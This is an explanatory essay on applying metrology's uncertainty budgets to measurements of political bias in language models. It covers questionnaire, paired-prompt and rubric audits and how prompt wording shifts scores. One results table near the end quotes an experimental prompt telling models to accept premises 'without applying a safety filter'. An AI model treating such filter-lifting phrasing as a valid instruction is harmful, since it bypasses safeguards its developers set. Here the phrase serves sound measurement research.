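# Uncertainty budgets for measurements of political and value bias in language models

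## What is an uncertainty budget, and why would a bias score need one?

An uncertainty budget is a table that lists the sources of doubt in a measurement, gives the size of each and combines them into one figure. Laboratories that calibrate weights, thermometers and electrical resistors routinely draw up these tables so that whoever receives a number can judge how far to trust it. The practice belongs to metrology, the science of measurement.

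Developers and academics now also measure political bias in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They publish scores for how far a model leans left or right, or how much better it serves one side's requests than the other's. Usually the score has no error bar, or has one that reflects only which questions the researchers happened to ask.

By metrologists' standards, such a result is incomplete. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review of machine learning, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) of Britain's national measurement institute write that a measurement is incomplete without a stated uncertainty. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation,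 repeatability and precision, and that simple changes to an experiment can greatly alter the results of evaluating a model's values.

### From a question to a score

Suppose an auditor wants to measure where a model stands on economic policy. The auditor first chooses the items, say 100 statements like "The government should raise the minimum wage". The auditor then puts each statement in a short prompt that tells the model what to do with it and how to format its answer ("agree or disagree, one word only"). Many chatbots also run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages, and the auditor has to decide whether to include it.

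Then the auditor sends the prompts and collects the answers. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring "agree" the first time and "disagree" the second. Some auditors ask once and others ask many times. Grading comes next. A one-word answer needs only a key that turns "agree" into +1 or −1, depending on which side the statement favours. A paragraph of prose needs a rater, either a person or a second language model, and a model in that role goes by the name of grader. Finally the auditor averages:

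S = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where gᵢ is the grade for item i and n is the number of items. The whole procedure from items to average is the instrument, and one published use of it is an audit.

Another competent auditor could have made several of the decisions behind this formula differently, and each can change S: the choice of the minimum wage as a topic, the demand for one word, the omission of a system prompt, the key and the equal weights.

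### Four kinds of instrument

Questionnaires are the oldest kind of bias test, because auditors could reuse ones written for people. They most often use the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz of 62 statements. For each statement, the respondent picks one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. The site converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, which it plots as a point on a plane. One score runs from economic left to economic right, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social matters.

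In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor writes two requests on the same contested topic, one from each side, and compares the help each one gets instead of asking for the model's opinion. For example, one prompt might request an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic, which develops Claude, used this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). A grader checks whether the two answers in each pair are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side and whether the model refuses either request. The company then averages the results over all pairs with equal weight.

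A third kind of instrument uses open questions that a user might ask, and grades the model's answers against a rubric. The rubric lists what counts as slanted, such as loaded vocabulary, a missing counterargument, or a political opinion that the model states as its own. Most teams can't read thousands of long answers, so a language model usually does the grading.

In the last kind of measurement, the auditor shows a model's answers to members of the public, often recording their party allegiance, and asks them which way each answer leans and how far. The score therefore measures perceived bias and depends on who was asked.

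### Error and uncertainty

In physics and engineering, too, each laboratory once stated uncertainty in its own way. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised the lack of international consensus and asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures to look into it. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which. This work eventually led to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which metrologists call the GUM. Its core text is now *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of the 1995 edition, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023)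 is a short introduction to the full set of documents.

The starting point is the measurand, the quantity one intends to measure. In its 2008 text, JCGM asks for the measurand to be specified completely enough that, for practical purposes, it has a single value. The detail needed depends on the accuracy required. For example, the specification of a steel bar's length must include the temperature and air pressure if the bar is to be measured to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. Quantities other than the measurand that affect the result are called influence quantities. Temperature is one for the bar, and the order of the answer options may be one for a questionnaire.

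JCGM distinguishes error from uncertainty. Error is the difference between a result and the value of the measurand, and it cannot be known exactly because that value is not known exactly. Uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given everything known about the measurement. A result with a large uncertainty may, by chance, have a very small error.

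Measurement error has a random part, which averages out over many observations, and a systematic part, which shifts results in the same direction however many observations are made. Metrologists also call the systematic part "bias", a separate meaning from the "bias" in political bias. When a laboratory recognises a systematic effect, it corrects for it and enters the remaining uncertainty about the correction in the budget. An unrecognised effect makes the result wrong without appearing in the budget.

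### Two ways to put a size on doubt

A Type A evaluation estimates an uncertainty by statistical analysis of repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as earlier data, a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar equipment. Both produce a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, and the GUM treats them alike afterwards.

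*The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a manual from the British accreditation body UKAS, illustrates both types with a room thermometer. In the Type A example, five readings in a row are 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C. Their mean is 23.2 °C and their standard deviation is 0.29 °C. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of five gives a standard uncertainty of 0.13 °C for the mean. The Type B example is the display's rounding to one decimal, which means any reading could be off by up to 0.05 °C either way. With no reason to prefer one value in that range, UKAS assumes that all are equally likely. The standard deviation of such a flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3, which here is 0.029 °C.

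JCGM argues that a Type B estimate, which can look like guesswork, can be as reliable as a standard deviation calculated from a small sample. A standard deviation from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24 percent, and one from fifty observations by 10 percent. Bias scores will need many Type B estimates, because an auditor can repeat a prompt a thousand times for little money but cannot draw a random sample from all the questionnaires that somebody might have written.

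### A budget for a ten-kilogram weight

The European association of accreditation bodies, EA (2022), gives a simple example in its guide to uncertainty in calibration. A laboratory wants to find the actual mass of a nominal 10 kg weight. It compares the weight with a reference weight in three rounds, on a balance built for such comparisons, and finds the unknown weight 20 mg heavier on average. The reference has a certified mass of 10,000.005 g, so the result is 10,000.025 g. This result has four sources of uncertainty.

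| Source | What the laboratory knows | Type | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the reference weight | Certificate gives ±45 mg with a coverage factor of 2 | B | 45/2 = 22.5 mg |
| Drift of the reference since its calibration | Within ±15 mg, judging from earlier calibrations | B | 15/√3 = 8.66 mg |
| Scatter of the weighings | Standard deviation of 25 mg from earlier tests; three rounds | A | 25/√3 = 14.4 mg |
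| Off-centre loading, magnetism and air buoyancy | Two separate limits of ±10 mg | B | 8.16 mg |
| **Combined** | | | **29.2 mg** |

The √3 in the third row comes from the laboratory's three rounds, while the √3 in the second comes from the flat distribution. EA lists air buoyancy in a separate row, which doesn't change the total. The GUM requires that the total not depend on how one groups the components.

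The combination is a root sum of squares:

√(22.5² + 8.66² + 14.4² + 8.16²) = 29.2 mg

Simply adding the uncertainties would give almost 54 mg, which is too much because independent errors seldom all go in the same direction. In general, each row also has a sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the result changes when the input changes by one unit, but here they all equal 1. Inputs that depend on one another need extra terms, and difficult cases need computer simulation. The combined standard uncertainty corresponds to a coverage of about 68 percent. For a wider interval, the laboratory multiplies it by a coverage factor, normally 2, and reports the result with this expanded uncertainty as 10,000.025 g ± 58 mg, with a coverage of roughly 95 percent. The rules forbid padding the figure to be safe. UKAS objects to any "comfort factor" because an interval that includes one no longer has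 the coverage stated for it.

The table also shows which improvements would reduce the uncertainty most. The reference weight accounts for about three-fifths of the combined variance. If the technicians repeated the weighing until the scatter vanished, the expanded uncertainty would fall only from 58 mg to 51 mg, while a better reference weight would reduce it far more. If the laboratory had reported only the scatter, the certificate would have given ±29 mg, half the full expanded uncertainty.

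### What the usual error bar covers

An audit that reports only a sampling interval is much like that last certificate. Suppose a model gives balanced answers on 90 percent of 1,000 items. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), a little under one percentage point, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 88 to 92 percent. This interval reflects only how far the score might move if the auditor drew another 1,000 items from the same pool and kept everything else the same. With 100,000 items the interval would be a tenth as wide, but any uncertainty from the choice of prompt, grader and scoring rule would remain.

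Even for the narrow question, the formula can understate the uncertainty. It assumes that items are independent, but they tend to come in related groups. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, or nine pairs per topic, and nine requests about the same topic provide less information than nine about different topics.

Anthropic warns that results "may fluctuate somewhat beyond the reported confidence intervals" from one evaluation to the next, and notes that every run generates fresh answers. Fresh answers alone should not cause much of this extra fluctuation. If the interval is calculated from the spread of grades across items, and the model answered each item once, that spread already includes the randomness of the answers. Adding it again would be what JCGM calls double-counting. If a score often landed well outside its interval on a second run, that would suggest something had shifted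 many grades at once, such as a revised system prompt, an updated model or a change in the grader.

The 2008 text of the GUM lists ten possible sources of uncertainty. The list was written with physical laboratories in mind, but most of its entries have a counterpart in a bias score.

| Entry in JCGM's checklist | Counterpart in a bias score | Inside the usual error bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete definition of the measurand | No agreed meaning of "political bias" | No |
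| Sample that does not represent the measurand | Items from one country's politics | No |
| Poorly known environmental conditions | Prompt wording, system prompt, hints about who is asking | No |
| Personal bias in reading a scale | A rater's own politics | No |
| Approximations in the method | Equal weight for every topic | No |
| Variation between repeated observations | Random choice of words in the answers | Yes, in most designs |

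The first entry matters for a bias score. Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it. The GUM mainly covers well-defined physical quantities that have an essentially unique value, and a model's politics may not be such a quantity.

JCGM's 2023 introduction warns that omitting sources of uncertainty from a budget can make results incompatible with one another and lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification. Both problems apply to bias scores too. Suppose one audit scores a model at 88 to 92 and another, using a different grader, scores the same model at 70 to 74. A reader who takes the intervals at face value must conclude that one team made a mistake. Including the missing sources might widen the intervals enough to make the two results consistent, but also rather uninformative.

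### Benchmarks as instruments

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo argued in *Metrology for AI* (2019) that a benchmark, a standard test on which researchers compare their systems, is a measuring instrument and should come with an instrument's specifications. In other sciences, researchers who report a length know how finely their ruler can measure. AI researchers regularly announced that one system had beaten another without checking whether the benchmark could detect a difference of that size.

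Their test case was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers scored a system by how well its ranking of the pairs correlated with the ranking from the average human ratings. Welty and colleagues looked first at repeatability, the spread of results when everything stays the same. The raters disagreed considerably, with an average standard deviation of 1.7 points per pair. When the team scored four published systems against each rater separately instead of against the average, the spread between raters was so large that no two systems differed significantly. This result probably understates how well the data can distinguish the systems. The reported statistics fit a test that treats each system's scores as a separate sample, but every system was scored against the same raters, so a paired test would have been more likely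 to detect differences.

Reproducibility is how much results vary when conditions such as the operator, the equipment or the date change. To measure it, Welty and colleagues twice collected the ratings again from new people. Some ratings had fallen sharply, such as the one for "Arafat" and "peace", which went from 6.73 to 1.19. Three of the systems had correlations of 0.74, 0.78 and 0.81 with the original ratings, but 0.56, 0.64 and 0.64 with the second new set. The scores dropped by between 0.14 and 0.18 although the systems hadn't changed, while the gap between the weakest and the strongest only went from 0.07 to 0.08. An error that affects every system alike distorts the individual scores but largely cancels out when they are compared. An auditor comparing the slant of two models may therefore need a different uncertainty budget, and possibly a much smaller one, than an auditor measuring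 the slant of a single model.

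## Is there a true value for a bias score to be uncertain about?

A sceptic can object that an uncertainty budget for bias scores assumes a true value that may not exist. A 10 kg weight has a mass whether or not a laboratory weighs it, but political bias may have no such value. It has no agreed definition, as Anthropic concedes, and people disagree about what an unbiased answer looks like, so the scale has no agreed zero. On this view, two audits that give a model different scores may both be right, because they measured different things under the same name, and an error bar on either score would be false precision.

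The gap has practical consequences. A US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government use, but three months later it was still unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

### Quantities that exist only through a procedure

Metrologists know this problem from the hardness of metals, which factories test by pressing a hard tip into a part. Low, Germak and Herrmann (2010), in *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements*, write that hardness is not a fundamental property of a material and can be measured only by following a defined test method. *Microform Calibration Uncertainties of Rockwell Diamond Indenters* contrasts hardness with length and mass, whose definitions do not depend on any method. Laboratories can therefore measure the same length in independent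 ways and use one method to find the systematic errors of another, but they cannot check a hardness test this way.

In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force and records the depth. It then raises the force to fifteen times as much, returns to the small force and records the depth again. If the tip has sunk by d millimetres between the two readings, the hardness is

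HRC = 100 − d / 0.002

One point therefore corresponds to two micrometres, and a tip that sinks by 80 micrometres gives a hardness of 60. The official specification, BIPM's *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition*, fixes the cone's angle at 120 degrees, its tip radius at 200 micrometres and the temperature at 23 °C. The full force must last five seconds. The metal keeps yielding under the load, so an operator who applies the force for ten seconds measures something slightly different.

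Once the procedure is defined, there is something to be uncertain about. No real machine follows the protocol exactly, so *Capability in Rockwell C Scale Hardness* treats uncertainty as a description of the difference between the measurement obtained and the one the protocol prescribes. When national scales still disagreed, *Establishing a common Rockwell hardness scale using geometrically calibrated standard diamond indenters* estimated that a common scale could have an expanded uncertainty of only about 0.2 points.

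The octane number of petrol is another example. It is the percentage of iso-octane in a blend with heptane that knocks as readily as the petrol in a standard test engine. Two standard methods use different engine conditions, and ordinary European petrol must reach 95 on one and 85 on the other. The petrol has two octane numbers because each method defines octane number differently, so neither number is a mistake.

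An auditor can do the same for bias. "The average score that this rubric gives to this model's answers to these prompts" has a value, and a second laboratory could try to reproduce it. A well-specified score can therefore have an uncertainty, even though the objection rules out one true value for "political bias" in general.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

Hardness is useful because engineers have decades of experience linking it to wear and strength. Even so, Low and colleagues caution that a machine calibrated on one material may not give good results on another. Bias scores have no comparable record, and a procedure can produce a very precise score that has little to do with what readers want to know.

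Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that the prompt demanded one name and forbade the model to hedge. Each model answered three times per race through its API, the interface that developers use to build a model into their own products. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, or 97 percent. The standard error of that share is under one percentage point, even if the three answers about each race always agree.

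A bias score also depends heavily on its definition. The model refused to answer 313 times out of 1,437, and Democrats made up only 75 percent of all its answers. The ChatGPT app refused the question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts had got the apps to recommend candidates, and that these recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

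The other model, Grok 4.7, had chosen Republicans in 92 percent of its major-party picks. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

A Princeton team tested what ordinary users get by having 160 people put election questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Graders found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. This result is much better evidence of whether ChatGPT is telling people how to vote than Convovo's 97 percent, which is more relevant to a company that wants to build a voting guide on the API. An auditor cannot use an uncertainty budget to decide which of these questions to ask. Social scientists treat that choice as a matter of validity, which needs separate evidence.

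### Definitional uncertainty

Few audits define their measurand as precisely as the Rockwell scale defines hardness. A looser definition allows several values, which creates definitional uncertainty.

Suppose an engineer asks for the length of a one-metre steel bar "at room temperature". Steel of that length expands by about 11.5 micrometres per degree. If room temperature can mean anything from 18 to 24 °C, the possible lengths span 69 micrometres. If all temperatures in this range are equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 34.5/√3, or about 20 micrometres. A better instrument would not reduce this uncertainty, but specifying "at 20 °C" in the request would remove it.

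The same arithmetic works for a bias score. An audit might report a model's "slant on political questions" on a scale from 0 to 1 without mentioning the length of the answers. If answers of unlimited length score 0.10 and answers of at most 50 words score 0.16, a reader who cannot tell which condition the claim refers to has a range of scores with a half-width of 0.03, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.017. If the grades of individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.2, the sampling uncertainty with 500 items would be only about 0.009.

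### Definition or budget?

An auditor has to decide which choices to write into the definition of the bias score and which to treat as sources of uncertainty. A workable rule is to imagine telling the intended reader that the auditor had chosen differently. The choice belongs in the definition if the reader would say the auditor had then measured something else, but if the reader would say the change shouldn't matter, any difference it makes to the score belongs in the uncertainty budget.

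| Choice | Part of the definition | Entry in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | One word, or as long as the model likes | 150 words or 200 |
| Language | English or Portuguese | Two equally good translations of an item |
| System prompt | None, or the one in the chat app | Rewording a bland instruction to be helpful |
| Topic list | US party platforms, or a Brazilian election | Which 100 topics the auditor took from that field |

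The right column depends on the reader as well as the auditor. A developer who will write a new system prompt wants to know how the model behaves across many prompts, so for that developer the spread between prompts is uncertainty. A user of the chat app encounters only one system prompt. Vetto, an evaluator whose benchmark includes a scenario on the 2026 Brazilian election, runs every model without a system prompt. Its scores therefore describe the models' default behaviour through the API and may not hold for the apps.

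Length is harder to place because models choose different lengths for themselves. One solution is to correct for it, as OpenAI does with its health benchmarks, where long answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. The company ran several models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives each model the score it would be expected to have at 2,000 characters. On the benchmark HealthBench, 500 characters are worth 2.99 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 with answers averaging 1,514 characters, so its adjusted score is

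52.1 + 2.99 × (2000 − 1514)/500 = 55.0

Correcting for answer length moves the older GPT-5.5 Instant, which wrote longer answers, only from 50.9 to 51.4, and widens the newer model's lead from 1.2 to 3.6 points. A bias auditor could similarly estimate how scores change with length, since a short answer leaves less room for the other side's arguments. But if the measurand is the slant that users encounter, each model's usual length is part of its behaviour and the auditor should not correct for it.

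*Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021) describes how an international working group makes similar decisions about which hardness test conditions to fix. The group first measures how strongly each condition affects the result, mostly by varying one while holding the others constant. It then fixes a single value where it can, and allows a range where one value would not suit every material. A laboratory that departs from a defined value uses the measured sensitivity to calculate how much uncertainty to add.

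The group disagreed over how long to apply the force. Longer times give more stable readings, but some of the times it considered were outside the limits that industry uses. It chose the longest times within those limits so that the official scale would still match the test that factories perform. Bias auditors are similarly tempted to ask for one-word answers, which are easier to reproduce than essays but further from what most people ask a chatbot for.

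An auditor can abuse the rule by defining the score so narrowly that the budget excludes every inconvenient source of uncertainty. A score for one fixed list of prompts, one model version and one grader might have almost no uncertainty, but it would support no claim about any other prompt. This abuse is much harder if the auditor writes the definition down before seeing the results, then words the headline as narrowly as the definition.

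### OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a working definition of political bias along with its scores. The company wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. The five prompts range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". All prompts are in US English, and the evaluation doesn't cover web search.

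A grader, the model GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

It then gives an overall score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores for two older models, 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent.

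A model that lectured users from the left and one that lectured them from the right could both score 0.138, so the score cannot indicate a model's position on a left–right scale.

The mix of prompts is part of the bias score's definition, because the models did well on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on charged prompts and 0.03 on the rest. Its average is 0.098 if 40% of the prompts are charged and 0.064 if 20% are, even though its behavior is the same. The choice of GPT-5 thinking as the grader belongs in the uncertainty budget, at least for readers who are interested in bias in general and not specifically in how that grader scores it.

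OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity and used them to check the grader. Even these score above zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. The scale therefore has an offset, which distorts percentage changes. If an older model scores 0.10 and a newer one 0.07, the score falls by 30 percent. But if a faultless answer would score 0.03, the excess over that score falls from 0.07 to 0.04, or by 43 percent. The difference between the two models is 0.03 in both cases.

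Whether to subtract the offset depends on its cause. If the grader sees slant in reference answers that have none, the offset is a systematic error and the auditor should correct for it. If the reference answers really are slightly slanted, the zero is already correct. An auditor who cannot tell might treat every offset from 0 to 0.03 as equally likely, subtract 0.015, and enter a standard uncertainty of 0.015/√3, or about 0.009, in the budget.

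OpenAI then applied the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. This estimate has a different measurand from the 0.138 figure, so the two are not directly comparable. The 0.138 is an average severity over prompts that the company wrote about politics, some of them to provoke the model, while the new estimate is a share of all responses, including those unrelated to politics. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries. An overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that 1 percent of political responses showed bias if one response in a hundred were political, and 10 percent if one in a thousand were.

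Results from other organisations can look even further apart. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed 90 percent of the time. Forum AI failed answers for problems with accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error. Its 90 percent and OpenAI's 0.01 percent could both be correct, because they measure different things. Ordinary users may have yet another measurand in mind. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than the measurements show.

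OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October 2026, still refers to the autumn 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores, although OpenAI had by then replaced the models evaluated. If it publishes new scores, readers will need to know whether the instrument has changed too. In the safety sections of its August update and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that graders and datasets change over time and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable.

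### Where zero lies

An offset from zero is a defect only if we know where zero should be, and instruments put it in different places. Questionnaires usually put it at the centre of the scale. Trakkr's *Political bias in AI*, a company's map of how models answer political questions, describes models closer to the middle as more neutral. But the middle depends on the questions. If a radical left-wing statement replaces a mild one, fewer people will agree with it and scores will move to the right. A model that answers at random also lands near the centre, so a central score doesn't necessarily reflect balanced views.

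Another possible zero point is the median voter's position, which an auditor can at least look up in opinion polls. But the auditor has to choose a country and a year. A model that matches the median American on health care may be well to the right of the median Briton. A shift in public opinion also gives an unchanged model a slant.

Defining zero bias as equal treatment avoids the need to locate a political centre. In Anthropic's paired prompts, zero means that both sides get equally good help. This definition comes closest to a physical zero, because the auditor only has to detect a difference between two answers. But someone still has to judge whether the two requests are mirror images. A request to defend a tax cut and one to defend a tax rise make a plausible pair, but many political disputes are not symmetrical, and the stronger case may deserve the more confident essay. Under this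 definition, a model that refuses both requests also counts as treating the sides equally.

Instruments score such refusals differently. Vetto rewards a model that cleanly declines to take sides when a user presses it. OpenAI counts a refusal as bias unless its own rules of conduct for models justify it. The same polite refusal could therefore improve a model's score on one instrument and worsen it on the other.

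A simpler criterion is equal space, which an auditor can check by counting the words or arguments for each side. But the auditor must first decide how many sides there are and which of them deserve space. Few people want an answer about vaccines to spend half its length on the claim that vaccines cause autism. OpenAI's rubric requires balanced coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone must decide whether they do for each topic.

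Some critics reject the search for a neutral point because a middle position is itself a position. In the United States of the 1850s, one compromise between abolishing slavery and extending it to new territories was to allow it only where it already existed. Someone who supported that compromise was not neutral about slavery. Presenting two sides evenly is also a judgement that the question is open. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan made a related point after The Washington Post tested several chatbots. Budak said that companies' decisions can build in biases beyond partisan politics, and asked for clarity about the values that companies hold (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*).

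The critics are right that no measurement can discover the neutral point, but metrology often manages without a natural zero. A metal that scores 0 on the Rockwell C scale still has some hardness, because the scale's designers chose to set zero where the tip sinks by 0.2 mm. Differences between two metals are still meaningful. A bias score can likewise be used to compare models, or to track one model over time, provided that the auditor states the convention that sets its zero. Another laboratory could test the claim that a model is "equally helpful to both parties on these paired requests". Calling the model "politically neutral" adds a judgement about where the zero ought to be, and no entry in an uncertainty budget can replace that judgement.

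## How much does a score move when only the prompt changes?

Two competent auditors who want to measure the same thing will still write different prompts. They might ask for the model's "opinion" or its "view", and list "strongly disagree" first or last. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) raised the concern that such choices matter, showing that a model's position on the Political Compass Test depends on the wording of the request.

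Rewording a single item can reverse a model's answer. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether it agreed that "innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures". It answered no, but it answered yes when the statement was reworded to say that a person "who has not committed any crime" need not "be anxious". Scattered flips like this would largely cancel over a long questionnaire, so the greater danger is a prompt that pushes many items in the same direction.

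### Three kinds of scatter

Suppose an auditor puts n items to a model under k different prompts and collects N answers in all. If the sources of variation are independent, the standard uncertainty u of the mean score follows from

u² = σ²(item)/n + σ²(run)/N + σ²(prompt)/k

Here σ(item) is the standard deviation of the items' average grades, σ(run) is the scatter of the model's answers when the auditor repeats an item under the same prompt, and σ(prompt) is the standard deviation of the whole test's score across prompts. A fuller formula has a fourth term for prompts that affect some items more than others, but that term shrinks with the number of item–prompt combinations and is usually small in a long test.

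The usual error bar covers variation across items and runs, but not across prompts. For example, a score between 0 and 1 might have standard deviations of 0.2 for items, 0.1 for runs and 0.03 for prompts.

| Design | Item term | Run term | Prompt term | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.032 |
| 50,000 items, one prompt | 0.0000008 | 0.0000002 | 0.0009 | 0.030 |
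| 500 items, 50 under each of ten prompts | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.014 |
| 500 items, all under each of ten prompts | 0.00008 | 0.000002 | 0.00009 | 0.013 |

In the first row, the auditor would report a standard error of 0.010, less than a third of the real uncertainty. Using a hundred times as many items would barely reduce that uncertainty, because every answer would still share the same prompt. Splitting the original 500 items among ten prompts more than halves it without adding any items.

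An auditor who uses only one prompt cannot estimate σ(prompt) from the audit's own data, because a single observation has no spread. The auditor then needs a Type B estimate from other people's experiments.

An auditor can drop the prompt term from the uncertainty budget if they define the score for one exact prompt, and the item term if they define it only for the 62 statements of the Political Compass.

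### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models to measure how much the prompt contributes to uncertainty in Political Compass scores. They used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion. They varied the language (14 in total), the wording of the instruction, whether a disclaimer came before the question, whether the question or the options came first, the symbols labelling the answers, and the order of the options.

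These choices allow 13,440 combinations without an assigned political role. The team drew 300 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a sample evenly over the settings of each factor, so every language came up about 21 times. It drew another 300 for each of five assigned roles, such as "authoritarian left", and repeated everything at three levels of numerical precision.

Just before a model answers, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In the main experiment, the researchers took the probabilities of the four answer symbols, rescaled them to add up to one, and calculated the expected score, instead of having the models write out their answers. This removes the randomness of sampling an answer from the score while keeping a record of how undecided the model was.

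They also needed the test's scoring rule, which its owners do not publish, so they submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitted a linear rule to the resulting scores. On 50 held-out sets, the rule was typically off by about 0.003 points on the scale from −10 to +10. It uses 18 statements for the economic axis and 43 for the social axis, and ignores one. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the score by 1.11 points for an average economic item and 0.47 points for an average social item. Because the economic axis has fewer items and each counts for more, the economic score of a model that answered at random would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points from run to run, compared with 1.2 for the social score.

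The variance of a score C over prompt configurations s then splits in two:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first part, which the team calls response entropy, is the average scatter of one pass through the questionnaire under a fixed prompt, and it corresponds to the run term. The second part is the variance of the expected score across prompts. Debevc and colleagues divide this variance into a factor-induced part, which they can trace to language, wording and the other factors they varied, and a residual that includes the effects of particular combinations of those factors.

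Language was one of the largest factors, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Putting the options before the question had a smaller effect, and numerical precision had the smallest. Nearly every factor was statistically significant in the seven larger models, but with 5,400 configurations per model, even a trivial effect would be. The size of the shift in points is therefore more informative.

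In a separate English-only experiment, the models wrote a free answer before choosing an option, and some of the effects were much larger. In the table, negative numbers mean further left or more libertarian.

| Change | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer before choosing, instead of choosing directly | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| The same, with the model's reasoning mode on | −1.91 | −1.54 |
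| Reasoning mode on instead of off (Qwen only) | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" | −0.01 to +0.81 | +0.59 to +3.12 |

The first two rows are based on only 12 matching prompts per model, and the intervals for the first row include zero. The reasoning mode also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not explain the whole change. Even so, the way of asking can matter more than the wording. Many auditors would specify these changes in the definition of the score instead of counting them in the uncertainty budget.

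Averaging over 300 configurations gives a far steadier score than a single prompt does. However, the variance from each factor should be divided by the number of settings the auditor tried for that factor, not by 300. The sample contains only 14 languages and five wordings of the instruction. If scores differ between languages with a standard deviation of 0.65, their average has a standard error of 0.65/√14, or 0.17 points, as an estimate for languages in general. Dividing by √300 would understate it as 0.04.

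### Answers that follow the format

Language models often favour an option because of its position or letter, regardless of its content. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and about +4.36 on the social axis. A reader would conclude that the model was firmly authoritarian, even though its answers did not depend on the statements.

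The size of this false score follows from the scoring rule. Agreeing counts as left-wing for nine economic items and right-wing for the other nine, so giving the same answer to all 18 produces no net score. The social items split 31 to 12, so 19 are left uncancelled. Each of those 19 contributes half of 0.47 points, for a total of about 4.5.

However, the direction looks reversed. An authoritarian would agree with most of the social statements, such as "An eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth". A model that disagreed with all of them should score as libertarian, and +4.36 fits a model that always agrees. The last row of the table above supports this, since models prompted to accept each premise agreed more and their social scores rose.

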